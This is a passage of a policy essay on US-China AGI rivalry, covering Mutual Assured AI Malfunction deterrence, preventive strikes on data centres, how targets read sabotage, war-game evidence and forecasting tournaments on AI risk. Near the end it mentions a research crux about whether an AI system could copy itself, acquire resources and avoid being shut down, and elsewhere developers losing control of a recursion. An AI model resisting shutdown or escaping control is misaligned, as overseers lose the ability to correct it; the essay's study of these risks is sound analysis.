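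Hendrycks and Khoja think both governments will understand the stakes. They say many American national security analysts already know the arguments, and they assume Chinese analysts are just as alert. They add that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI, nor cyber commands to prepare attacks on its data centres. This is a good argument that both countries will have the means of sabotage ready, but a weaker one that anyone will order an attack, since a president or party leader would have to believe in the danger too.

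The available evidence suggests that China's leaders may not see an American AGI project as an urgent threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND briefly reviews this evidence and finds that most reports agree that Chinese experts see no moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching and expect a more gradual competition. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, adds that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. IAPS still expects China to watch American projects closely and well. China could therefore have excellent intelligence about an American project but misjudge how much it matters.

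How long a recursion would last is also disputed. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, argues that it could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. Even on that timescale, two governments need to recognise the danger at roughly the same time. If one recognised it six months after the other, they would disagree about the danger for half of a year-long recursion.

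### Whether the threat is credible

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that MAIM describes how governments would behave. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they argue that nuclear deterrence works partly because a launch is unmistakable and the victim can see who did it. AI, by contrast, advances in small steps. A rival can always wait for one more, and nobody knows which step should trigger an attack.

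The definition of recursion shows how hard this is. The AI Futures Project's forecasters attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic to AI. This is still assisted research by Hendrycks and Khoja's definition, because people remain involved. But people could hand over their decisions one at a time, and a foreign intelligence service would have to work out when they had handed over the last important one.

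Wildeford and Delaney also point out that a government would need very high confidence before it risked a war over AI. Firing missiles at a data centre is an unacceptable response to training a model, which is normal and legal. China's leaders might therefore fail to react while the United States gained a decisive advantage, or might make a threat that Washington mistook for a bluff. Even if they understood the danger, they might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

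That last possibility is serious because the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar statements by American generals to argue that vague threats can deter. Their evidence is that no rival has taken down the American power grid, even though nobody knows exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. But if vague nuclear threats deter cyberattacks, they might also deter the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

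Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr made another objection in a RAND commentary in March 2025. They argued that stopping an AI project voluntarily leaves a country about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so a country under threat might as well continue and hope that the attack fails or never comes. If it reached superintelligence first, it could prevent the attack altogether. They also doubted that China or the United States could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other country without using nuclear weapons.

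Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop the project. It might persuade a developer to avoid the most alarming methods, such as full recursion, and use slower ones. A developer that continued using them would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. This answers part of the objection, because a country can often change how it builds AI without giving it up. The reply is weaker for a country that thinks recursion is the only way to win and that the race will be over within a year.

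The RAND researchers worried most that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Since neither side could tell when the critical moment had come, the researchers expected a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence. They think MAIM would make an existing danger more orderly by giving governments steps short of war and a reason to accept inspections.

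Whether they are right depends on what would happen without MAIM. If governments would threaten each other's projects anyway, agreed steps and inspections could only help. But if most leaders currently see no reason to attack a data centre, a doctrine of preparing for such attacks could create the danger it is meant to manage. The evidence about Chinese experts supports the second view for now, though Mazarr expects it could change if a single, profound threshold appeared.

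Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would continue its own research, improve its intelligence about the other, and disperse and protect its AI systems. He thinks superintelligence will arrive through many uneven steps, so no single advance will give either country complete dominance. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to concentrate on surviving the transition, whatever course it takes.

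Better protection has an advantage over MAIM because it can work even if the two governments disagree about timelines. An attacker gains little from a missile strike if the target can resume training elsewhere within a fortnight, whether AGI is one year away or twelve. Mazarr's promises of restraint are more fragile, because a government that came to expect a decisive defeat within months would be tempted to break them.

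### Attacks to keep a monopoly on AGI

MAIM is mainly a plan for countries that fear falling behind, but the country in front may be more likely to attack, according to *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). The paper considered three scenarios in which fear of a rival's AGI might lead to preventive war, and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. A country that already had AGI seemed more likely to attack to keep its monopoly than a country without AGI was to attack to prevent one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusions.

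They base the analysis on four variables, which the newsletter Import AI quotes:

- the kind of shift in the balance of power that a government expects
- how well different preventive measures would work
- what those measures would cost
- how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems

They found that the odds are highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect rapid change and lasting benefits from being first.

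Timelines mainly affect the first variable. A government that thinks AGI will arrive next year expects a sudden shift, while one that thinks it is twelve years away has time to build up its own programme, find allies or steal the technology. The other variables can still prevent a war, because even a government with very short timelines has little reason to bomb a data centre if the rival can replace it quickly, or if the government thinks the two countries can live together afterwards.

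A monopolist may be more willing to attack than a government trying to prevent a monopoly, because it faces less uncertainty. The government trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, against a country that may be years from AGI and can retaliate. A monopolist already knows what AGI can do, and may have better weapons and defences because of it. It can also value delay more easily, because a true delay of six months gives it six more months without a competitor, whereas before anyone has AGI the same delay may or may not change who finishes first.

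Smaller attacks could be likely even if war is not. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter because the losses would be so obvious. Limited or deniable attacks seem safer and cheaper, but one could grow into a war that neither side wanted. Burdette and Demelash's low figure is also based on their judgement of scenarios, because no country has yet had AGI to defend.

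Mueller's claim that leaders' beliefs matter more than the true pace of progress applies to all four variables. A country could be years from AGI and still provoke an attack if its rival thought it was months away. He cites Japan in 1941 as an example of strategic desperation leading a country into a disastrous war, and thinks China's leaders might feel similarly desperate if they expected to lose the race decisively. He therefore advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces.

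### A proposal to plan for strikes on China

The proposals became more specific in August 2026, when *Superpowers and AGI*, a CNAS study by Jacob Stokes, recommended that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, also wanted the government to track the resources going into AGI and the performance thresholds that frontier systems reach. He wanted the United States to be ready to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China developed it first.

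Stokes wanted officials to examine options ranging from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes. The military options included strikes on the data centres that trained and ran a Chinese AGI system, and preventive strikes before one existed. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action.

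Stokes also warned that military strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to a passage that the French technology site Developpez translates in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. Sabotage by other means might be safer. A state that had fallen behind could infiltrate the leader's AGI systems or attack them through computer networks. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes's view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Even this cautious claim is in some tension with the American declaration of 2018.

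Stokes's study assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging when it will arrive, and works through four phases, from a race in which neither country has AGI to a world in which both do. Stokes acknowledges that the phases may blur together if nobody can observe AGI emerging. American officials would then have the problem that Wildeford and Delaney describe, and might not know which phase they were in when they had to decide whether to strike.

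The United States is months ahead in frontier models, so Stokes was mainly planning for a surprise, such as a Chinese breakthrough in robotics or another kind of "embodied" AI. American intelligence would probably be at its worst in such a case. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington non-profit, warned that striking Chinese data centres over what they might do in future would be extremely reckless and could start a war between two nuclear powers.

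### What a target can infer from a strike

Suppose a missile disables a government's largest AI training site, and the government has to work out why. It can start with what the attacker risked. Openly striking a major power risks retaliation and perhaps war, so the attacker presumably expected to gain something worth that risk.

In the bell-curve model used earlier, a six-month delay raised the attacker's chance of being first by 82 percentage points with short timelines and by 10 with long ones. If being first is worth 100 units to the attacker, the strike is therefore worth 82 units in the first case and 10 in the second.

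The target then compares those gains with the losses it thinks the attacker expected. If it puts those losses at about 40 units, from retaliation and sanctions, the strike makes sense only with short timelines, so the target concludes that the attacker expects AGI soon and is trying to win. It will probably expect more strikes too, because an attacker that accepted such losses once may accept them again.

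A strong deterrent makes this conclusion more alarming. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to MAIM in which the United States commits to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI. This would raise the attacker's losses from a strike, perhaps from 40 units to 70, and prevent many attacks. But if an attack came anyway, the Americans would have to conclude that the attacker was either desperate, because it was almost certain that the race was about to end, or had misunderstood the threat.

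An attack suggests, but does not prove, that the attacker expects AGI soon. An attacker with long timelines might value being first at 500 units, so a 10-point gain in its chance of being first would be worth 50 and justify the same strike. The attack therefore shows how much the attacker valued the delay, which depends on both its timeline and the stakes it sees. Leaders also misjudge costs, and a government that considers its strike restrained may have expected almost no retaliation.

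If the target initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival expects AGI soon, then in 1,000 crises like this one, it would expect the rival to have short timelines in 200 and long timelines in 800. If short-timeline governments would launch an open strike in 10% of their crises and long-timeline governments in 0.5%, the first group would launch 20 strikes and the second 4. After a strike, the target should therefore think there is an 83% chance (20 of 24) that the attacker expects AGI soon.

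Those percentages are invented, but the calculation shows that a strike is informative only if governments with short timelines are much more likely to launch it than governments with long ones. The table applies the same calculation to other kinds of attack, again with invented numbers and a starting probability of 20%.

| Kind of attack | Chance of it with short timelines | Chance of it with long timelines | Target's estimate afterwards that the attacker expects AGI soon |
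|---|---|---|---|
| Open strike in peacetime | 10% | 0.5% | 83% |
| Strike to force a concession | 10% | 4% | 38% |
| Cheap covert sabotage | 50% | 30% | 29% |
| Strike during another war | 60% | 50% | 23% |

### Attacks with other explanations

Cheap sabotage is weak evidence of when a government expects AGI, because almost anyone might attempt it. Mueller notes that some attacks on AI would cost very little, so a government may try one even if success is very unlikely. A government that thinks AGI is fifteen years away could still plant a fault in a rival's software, as it might in any important industry. It would stand to lose much more if the rival traced the attack.

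Covert attacks also leave the target unsure whether it was attacked. As with Stuxnet, the operators' screens might look normal, and engineers could mistake sabotage of a training run for a bug. If they later found proof of one attack, they might blame the rival for every failure of the past year. The attacker would then seem far more determined than it was, and the target might conclude that it was in a race after all, against a rival that expected to build AGI soon.

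An expensive strike can be worthwhile as a bargaining tool even when the delay itself is worth almost nothing. A government might hit a data centre to show that it could hit ten more, then offer to stop in return for lower tariffs or the withdrawal of troops. The target has to know what to concede, so the attacker would normally make a demand. If it makes none, it is more likely to be trying to win the race. A demand to stop training is ambiguous, because it could come from an attacker following Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) or from one that wants time to overtake its rival.

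In a war that has already begun, the attacker has accepted most of the consequences of fighting, and a data centre is one target among many. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres and Ukraine's on Yandex's both had plausible motives unrelated to AGI. Mueller expects that China or the United States might attack the other's AI sector during a war over Taiwan, either to coerce the other side or to weaken its armed forces and economy. The choice of site would still be some evidence of whether the attacker meant to delay AGI, because a strike on a remote site that only trains models is harder to explain on military grounds than a strike on a data centre that serves the armed forces.

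A government might also sabotage a rival's project because it fears an unsafe system. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a recursion would alarm even a country's allies, since they too would suffer if its developers lost control. The target would be right to conclude that a government that struck for this reason expected very powerful AI soon, but that government might not want to build it first. The target could easily miss this distinction and prepare for a race against an opponent that wanted everyone to stop.

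The attacker's next steps with its own programme would help to separate the two motives. The target could take the attacker's fear seriously if the attacker paused its largest training runs and let outsiders verify the pause, but the fear would look like an excuse if the attacker used the six months to train a bigger model. This test could still mislead, because a frightened government might keep training if it didn't trust the target to stop.

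These possibilities cast doubt on Hendrycks and Khoja's expectation that the target would take early escalation as a sign that it had crossed a line. The first attacks under MAIM would be small and perhaps secret, which makes them the hardest to interpret. Later attacks would be large enough to show that the attacker was serious, but the target might take them for the start of an attempt to win. An attacker could not remove this doubt just by calling its strike defensive, since one trying to win would say the same.

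A strike might also change the target's forecast. Its leaders could reason that the attacker had spied on their laboratories and seen something they had missed, which is plausible if a private company was doing the work and telling its government little. A complacent government might then expect AGI sooner and hurry to build it.

### When the target suspects a pretext

If the target's leaders think AGI is a fantasy or decades away, they may not believe that anyone would risk an attack to prevent it, even if the attacker says that was the reason. They would then look for another motive, such as crippling a competing industry or preparing for a wider war.

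The calculation above shows how this can happen. Suppose the target initially sees a 2% chance, instead of 20%, that its rival expects AGI soon. The same open strike raises its estimate only to 29%. It still thinks the attacker probably has long timelines, so it attributes the strike to some other motive.

How the target interprets sabotage depends on what it thinks the attacker believes about AI, which can differ from what the target believes. Chinese leaders could think AGI is distant and still recognise that many Americans sincerely expect it within a few years, as American companies constantly say. Officials are likely to see the AGI rationale as a pretext when they assume that their rivals privately share their view of AGI and treat everything the rivals say about it as marketing.

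One Chinese reaction to Stokes's proposal came close to this. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article from the nationalist news site Guancha, complained that the proposal used a technology that did not yet exist as a reason to attack China's civilian infrastructure. It accused some American politicians and think-tank staff of trying to politicise and militarise technology, and said technological competition was no reason for war. The article reported Stokes's reasoning about AGI but did not consider whether it was sincere.

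Guancha also acknowledged that a think tank's report is not an American government decision. An angry article about a proposal is weak evidence of how Beijing would interpret a real strike, but it is consistent with Chinese officials' view of the chip controls as economic coercion. Those officials could see a strike on a data centre as a continuation of the same policy.

An attacker facing this suspicion would find it hard to explain itself. If it kept saying that AGI was only months away, the target would think it was repeating a rehearsed excuse. Publishing intelligence about the project might be more convincing, but it would expose the attacker's sources, and the target's own experts might conclude from the same evidence that the project was an ordinary language model. The target could then move forces towards whatever it believed the attacker really wanted, and the attacker might take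 those movements as proof that the target had been planning to use its AI for war.

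## Crisis exercises in which players judged how much time was left

No government is known to have had to decide whether to attack a rival's AGI project, so the closest evidence of how officials would reason comes from exercises in which people play them. RAND has run the largest series. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations, intended to prepare policymakers, companies and others for the disruption that advanced AI might cause.

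Rich Girven, writing for RAND in October 2025, counted 52 runs of the exercises in the previous year, using nine scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders spent more than 1,400 player hours on them. Each session lasts two hours, so the average run had about 13 players. In Robot Insurgency, the players formed a mock Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*).

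### Two Moonshots

The scenario most relevant to timelines is Two Moonshots, in which players learn that China has given itself a year to build AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarize six runs in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. About 80 people took part, if the runs were of typical size. They played senior American officials, and a facilitator acting as the National Security Advisor led the discussion. Players considered courses of action that their staffs had prepared, then recommended one to the president.

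In the first turn, American intelligence agencies reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company announced that it had crossed a performance threshold it said represented AGI, and asked for direct government support.

Players could not take either report at face value. A 12-month programme makes sense only if AGI is already close, and a company that wants public support has a reason to exaggerate. Players therefore spent much of the discussion on whether the technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to get better at finding out what developers were doing in the United States and abroad.

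Many players wanted to help American companies go faster. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations, and they identified ways to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Some recommended acting against China's programme. Others were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing, because they worried more about unsafe AI than about falling behind.

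Players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had to respond to AGI, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Players who had all read the same 12-month figure could therefore still disagree about how urgent the situation was. For example, someone who thinks of AGI as software that does office work might expect it to take years to alter the military balance, while someone who thinks of it as a system that improves itself might expect it to take weeks.

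Players who believed that AGI would bring a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which the government would have had to bypass its usual procedures to carry out. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players wanted a quick way to assess whether the advantage would last, since a lead that disappears within months would justify much less risk.

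These results fit the earlier calculation, in which the value of a delay depended on how much it changed a country's chance of being first and on what being first was worth. But the exercise can't separate the two. A player who thinks AGI will decide everything may also be inclined to think that little time is left, and one who already favours confronting China may adopt both beliefs as a justification. Predd and colleagues write that players' beliefs "motivated" their recommendations, but they inferred this from the discussions, since everyone received the same scenario and nobody assigned the beliefs at random. They also describe the main positions without reporting how many players held each.

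The second turn makes the value of a delay harder to judge. If the company was right, the United States already had AGI, so slowing China down could no longer affect who got it first. It could only lengthen the American monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash considered the more likely reason for a preventive attack. A player who doubted the company might think the race was still close and that a few months could decide it. Players who agreed that China needed another year could value the same delay for different reasons.

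Two Moonshots is also evidence about only one side. Players decided what to do about a rival's programme, but nobody bombed or sabotaged the players' own, so the results are of little help in predicting how a target would respond to losing six months.

### Attacks by the runner-up in Intelligence Rising

An older game, Intelligence Rising, did let players attack each other. Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, though a few at conferences had 20 to 60.

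In each turn, a team divides its research effort among AI projects and takes up to two other actions it invents, such as signing a treaty or hacking a competitor. Teams choose without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep some choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. The teams are working towards "radically transformative AI", the top level of the game's technology tree, meaning either AGI or a comparably powerful collection of AI services.

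In "quite a few games" the team or alliance in second place attacked the leader to stop it from reaching AGI. In one typical example, China and Tencent discovered that Alphabet was close and launched a joint cyber operation to halt its research or enable them to steal the results. Military force seldom mattered much before the end of a game, except around Taiwan. Near the end it became another way for the runner-up to slow the leader, and in a few games a team used nuclear weapons.

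Diplomacy also suffered when time was short. Governments often began negotiating as radically transformative AI approached, but they usually failed to agree on terms. When they did sign a hurried agreement, one side often broke it and a conflict followed in the final minutes of the game. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the technology a chance to wait. Imminent safety concerns never led a team to wait, although many players knew about the risks.

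The facilitators conclude that a runner-up without a treaty protecting its independence will probably feel justified in attacking, because it could see the other side's success as a threat to its existence. They say the games have made them much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. They observed only that players attacked when a rival was close to winning, and they infer that real governments would have the same fear.

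The rules may also have encouraged attacks. Players had formal conditions for winning, and the game ended soon after someone reached the top of the technology tree. A team that attacked on the last turn never had to govern a country after the retaliation, as real leaders would. The cluster of late attacks is therefore weaker evidence about the effects of short timelines than it first appears.

China sometimes used force in response to American companies racing each other and neglecting safety, so fear of defeat was not the only motive. As the previous section described, the target of such an attack could easily misread it as an attempt to win. Such confusion was likely in the game because teams often acted deceptively in private while claiming in public to be honest.

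The facilitators also noticed that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up conventional forces, perhaps because teams could do it in secret. Yet players seemed to think that using cyber weapons broke fewer norms. If officials share that view, they may be quick to try to covertly sabotage a rival's AI.

### Chip shortages in the game

Intelligence Rising also offers some evidence about delays caused by cutting off supplies. When one team disrupted another's chip supply, AI progress tended to slow but not stop, while mistrust and instability grew. In one example, China blocked Taiwan's semiconductor exports, which slowed research by the American companies, and the United States retaliated. The two sides contained the escalation, but the game's score for global stability still fell.

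Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. In around a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main factor in China's actions towards the island. In these games, Chinese forces invaded and seized the factories of TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker. This set Western companies back significantly, and China sometimes gained computing power if it could restart production.

China is the attacker in these examples, but the real export controls are American. The games are therefore more useful as a warning about how Washington might respond to a chip shortage than as a guide to how Beijing has responded to one. They suggest that an imposed delay can cause a crisis even when both sides know it won't end the target's programme.

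However, the facilitator partly decided how much a blockade slowed a team down. The rules combined a team's researchers, data and chips into a single research capacity, and the designers modeled computing power separately only after a player asked for it. So the finding that shortages slow AI without stopping it partly reflects what the designers already thought. The retaliation is better evidence because players chose it themselves.

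The game also cannot show the value of a six-month delay. The United States holds a presidential election every second turn, so a turn lasts about two years and six months is only a quarter of one. Two or more teams often reached radically transformative AI in the same final turn. The game treats them as tied, but in reality they could have been many months apart.

### Missing players and scripted timelines

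Intelligence Rising has the longer record, but much of it depends on memory. Its three facilitators filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games. They also helped design the game and write the study, and they acknowledge that all of this may have biased their conclusions. A fourth author, who had not run any of the games, led a structured process for comparing their recollections. This helps, but it can't recover details that nobody wrote down. The study therefore gives no rate of attack more precise than phrases such as "quite a few games".

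Twenty-one of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, six in continental Europe and one in Singapore, and eight were fully remote. Participants tended to come from groups already interested in AI risk, and the five conference games were all at effective altruism events, where concern about AI is common. The players were therefore not a cross-section of officials, and they may have found it easier than most officials to believe that AGI was close.

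Senior officials have taken part in other exercises, but these were about different problems. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France formed mock cabinets of 15 to 20 people. They dealt with criminals using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, not with a rival state trying to reach AGI first.

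None of these exercises shows how real Chinese decision-makers would act. The Intelligence Rising facilitators observed that "China" was usually more consistent than the United States and at least as careful about safety, but this describes how mostly Western players imagined China. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, CSIS ran a cyber crisis exercise in July 2026 in which members of two congressional committees played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. Its developers had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. That might help it imitate Chinese hackers, but past operations can't show whether China's leaders expect AGI in two years or twenty, and the evidence about what they expect is mixed.

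The designers also chose the timelines. Two Moonshots gave every player a 12-month deadline, and in Intelligence Rising the technology tree determined which advances were possible and in what order. Players today might find the 12-month deadline easier to believe than players did in 2025. Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast by a lot within three months in 2026, so a player could go through Two Moonshots twice in a year and recommend different things.

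Neither Two Moonshots nor Intelligence Rising gave opposing sides different forecasts. In Two Moonshots, the disagreement was among advisers to the same president. In Intelligence Rising, all teams worked from the same technology tree, although they could hide their research from each other, so one team might know less than another about how close a rival was.

### How to test the effect directly

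A direct test would give two players the same facts about a strike and vary only what their advisers say about AGI. One would govern the attacking country and the other the target. Both would read that the target is four months ahead, that a missile has disabled its largest training site and that the true delay will be six months. Deaths and repair costs would also be the same in every game. Each player would then receive a randomly chosen briefing in which advisers predict that AGI is either one year or twelve years away.

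The Two Moonshots players disagreed about how much time was left partly because they defined AGI differently, so the briefings would define it by a list of tasks. Players would also write down their own forecasts before and after reading the briefing, so that the organisers could tell a player who believed it and stayed calm from one who ignored it.

The attacker would privately predict the target's response on a fixed scale, from a diplomatic protest to a major military attack. The target would choose its response on the same scale and estimate how much the strike had reduced its chance of being first. The most important result would be the difference between the predicted and chosen responses.

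If the earlier bell-curve model is right and attackers wrongly expect the target to share their timeline, attackers should underestimate the response most when they have the twelve-year briefing and the target has the one-year briefing. If targets with the twelve-year briefing retaliate just as strongly as those with the one-year briefing, the lost months matter less than the model predicts. The target may just be angry that somebody fired a missile at its territory. A second version of the exercise with cheap, hidden sabotage would help check this, because there would be no explosion or deaths to provoke a response.

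The test should also vary what being first is worth, which Two Moonshots could not do. Half the players with each timeline would read that the first country to build AGI will dominate for decades, and the other half would read that the loser will catch up within months. If only the first group retaliates strongly, whatever its timeline, beliefs about first-mover advantage explain most of the retaliation. Another version could tell players with the twelve-year briefing that the current lead is almost certain to last. According to the model, they should then react much like players who expect AGI next year, because long timelines make a delay less harmful only by making the winner uncertain.

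Researchers have used games as experiments. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, describes Signal, a game whose designers used its data to study how low-yield nuclear weapons affect escalation. They later built another, Tantalus, to examine how well deterrence works in cyberspace. Such games produce many decisions under controlled conditions, whereas a typical crisis exercise produces one long discussion.

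The test would need far more than six runs. Suppose the target's average response differs by half a standard deviation between the two timelines, a moderate effect. Researchers would need about 63 games with each target briefing, or 126 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Six runs split into two groups of three would reliably detect only a difference of well over two standard deviations, which is very large for human behaviour.

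Running 126 games takes 252 players with one person on each side, but more than 3,000 with 13 on each side, as in a typical RAND session. A two-player format, such as that of RAND's game Breakwater, described in April 2026, is more practical for a large test. But a person playing alone at a screen doesn't have to persuade a cabinet or listen to a general who disagrees. The organisers could run the large test first, then hold a few games with full teams of experienced officials to see whether players still reason the same way when they have to argue with teammates.

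Game designers should avoid announcing which turn will be the last, so that players have to worry about what happens after they attack. They should also interview players at the end. Another article in War on the Rocks argues that a game's value lies partly in how and why players reach their decisions, especially when they play only once or twice. A target might retaliate because it thinks it has lost the race or because it expects another missile, and observers couldn't tell which from the response alone.

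Chinese players would be the hardest to recruit and the most valuable. Serving officials would probably refuse, but retired officials and scholars might take part, using the same briefings in Chinese. Some should play without any briefing about AGI, so that the organisers could see whether they mention a deadline unprompted or treat the strike as an attack on their economy.

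## Whether forecasters who share evidence come to agree

The players in RAND's exercise read the same scenario and still disagreed about how much time was left. A longer discussion might have led them to agree, and any shared forecast between rival governments would depend on discussion having a similar effect. Governments also have reasons to mislead each other, so an easier test is whether people without such reasons can agree. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has run two long experiments on this question and now surveys a panel about AI every month.

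### The persuasion tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022 the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which people estimated dangers to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the 169 participants were 89 experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war and 80 superforecasters, so called because they had made unusually accurate short-range predictions in earlier tournaments. The participants went through four stages, working in teams to revise their forecasts and their reasons.

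Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so the Forecasting Research Institute instead offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately guessed what other participants would predict, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

The two groups were furthest apart on AI. The median AI expert saw a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other's views over four months of argument.

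The groups also had different timelines. Both forecast when a single AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine. The median AI expert answered 2046 and the median superforecaster 2060. The superforecasters were very unsure, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, so they considered the experts' date quite possible.

Discussion brought the superforecasters closer to each other. Hadshar reports that the spread of their dates fell by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered this question, so one or two changing their minds could explain the growth.

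Some participants blamed the format. One commented under the announcement that written threads didn't suit such complicated subjects, and another recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the question. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they wouldn't soon be embarrassed by a wrong answer. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. But someone who sincerely expects progress to accelerate would make the same forecasts, because acceleration makes little difference at first and an enormous one later. The worried participants also overestimated how worried others were about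 the long run, which is harder to explain by an expectation of accelerating progress.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and closer contact. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The worried participants were all experts on the subject, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

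In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptics and worried participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31. At the start, the median worried participant saw a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic saw a 0.10% chance. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. By the end, the medians were 20% for the worried participants and 0.12% for the sceptics.

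Even that small movement had little to do with the discussion. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, three of them because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, doubts that more time would have helped, and says in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that there is no evidence people would have agreed after 1,000 hours.

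Adversarial collaborations in other fields have had mixed results too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the participants surveyed said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

Participants in the 2023 project mainly looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. They wanted ones that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought there was about a 1% chance of this, but such a finding would raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The worried group would become less worried if there were no such finding by 2030.

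Even so, participants' own figures implied that learning the answer would narrow a typical pair's gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Near-term economic effects and progress on most AI capabilities, which dominate public debate about AI, did not seem to be strong cruxes.

The two sides also differed on which questions would most change their estimates. The sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and AI systems harmfully seeking power. The worried participants' questions were mostly about alignment, but a war between major powers by 2030 would also have changed their estimates a lot. Karger thinks they may have expected such a war to speed up investment in AI. If they were right, an attack meant to delay a rival's AI could start a war that brings AGI closer.

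Despite their different estimates of catastrophe, the two groups largely agreed about how capable AI would become this century. The sceptics saw a 90% chance, and the worried group an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would exceed people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

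### How the 2022 forecasts have scored

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

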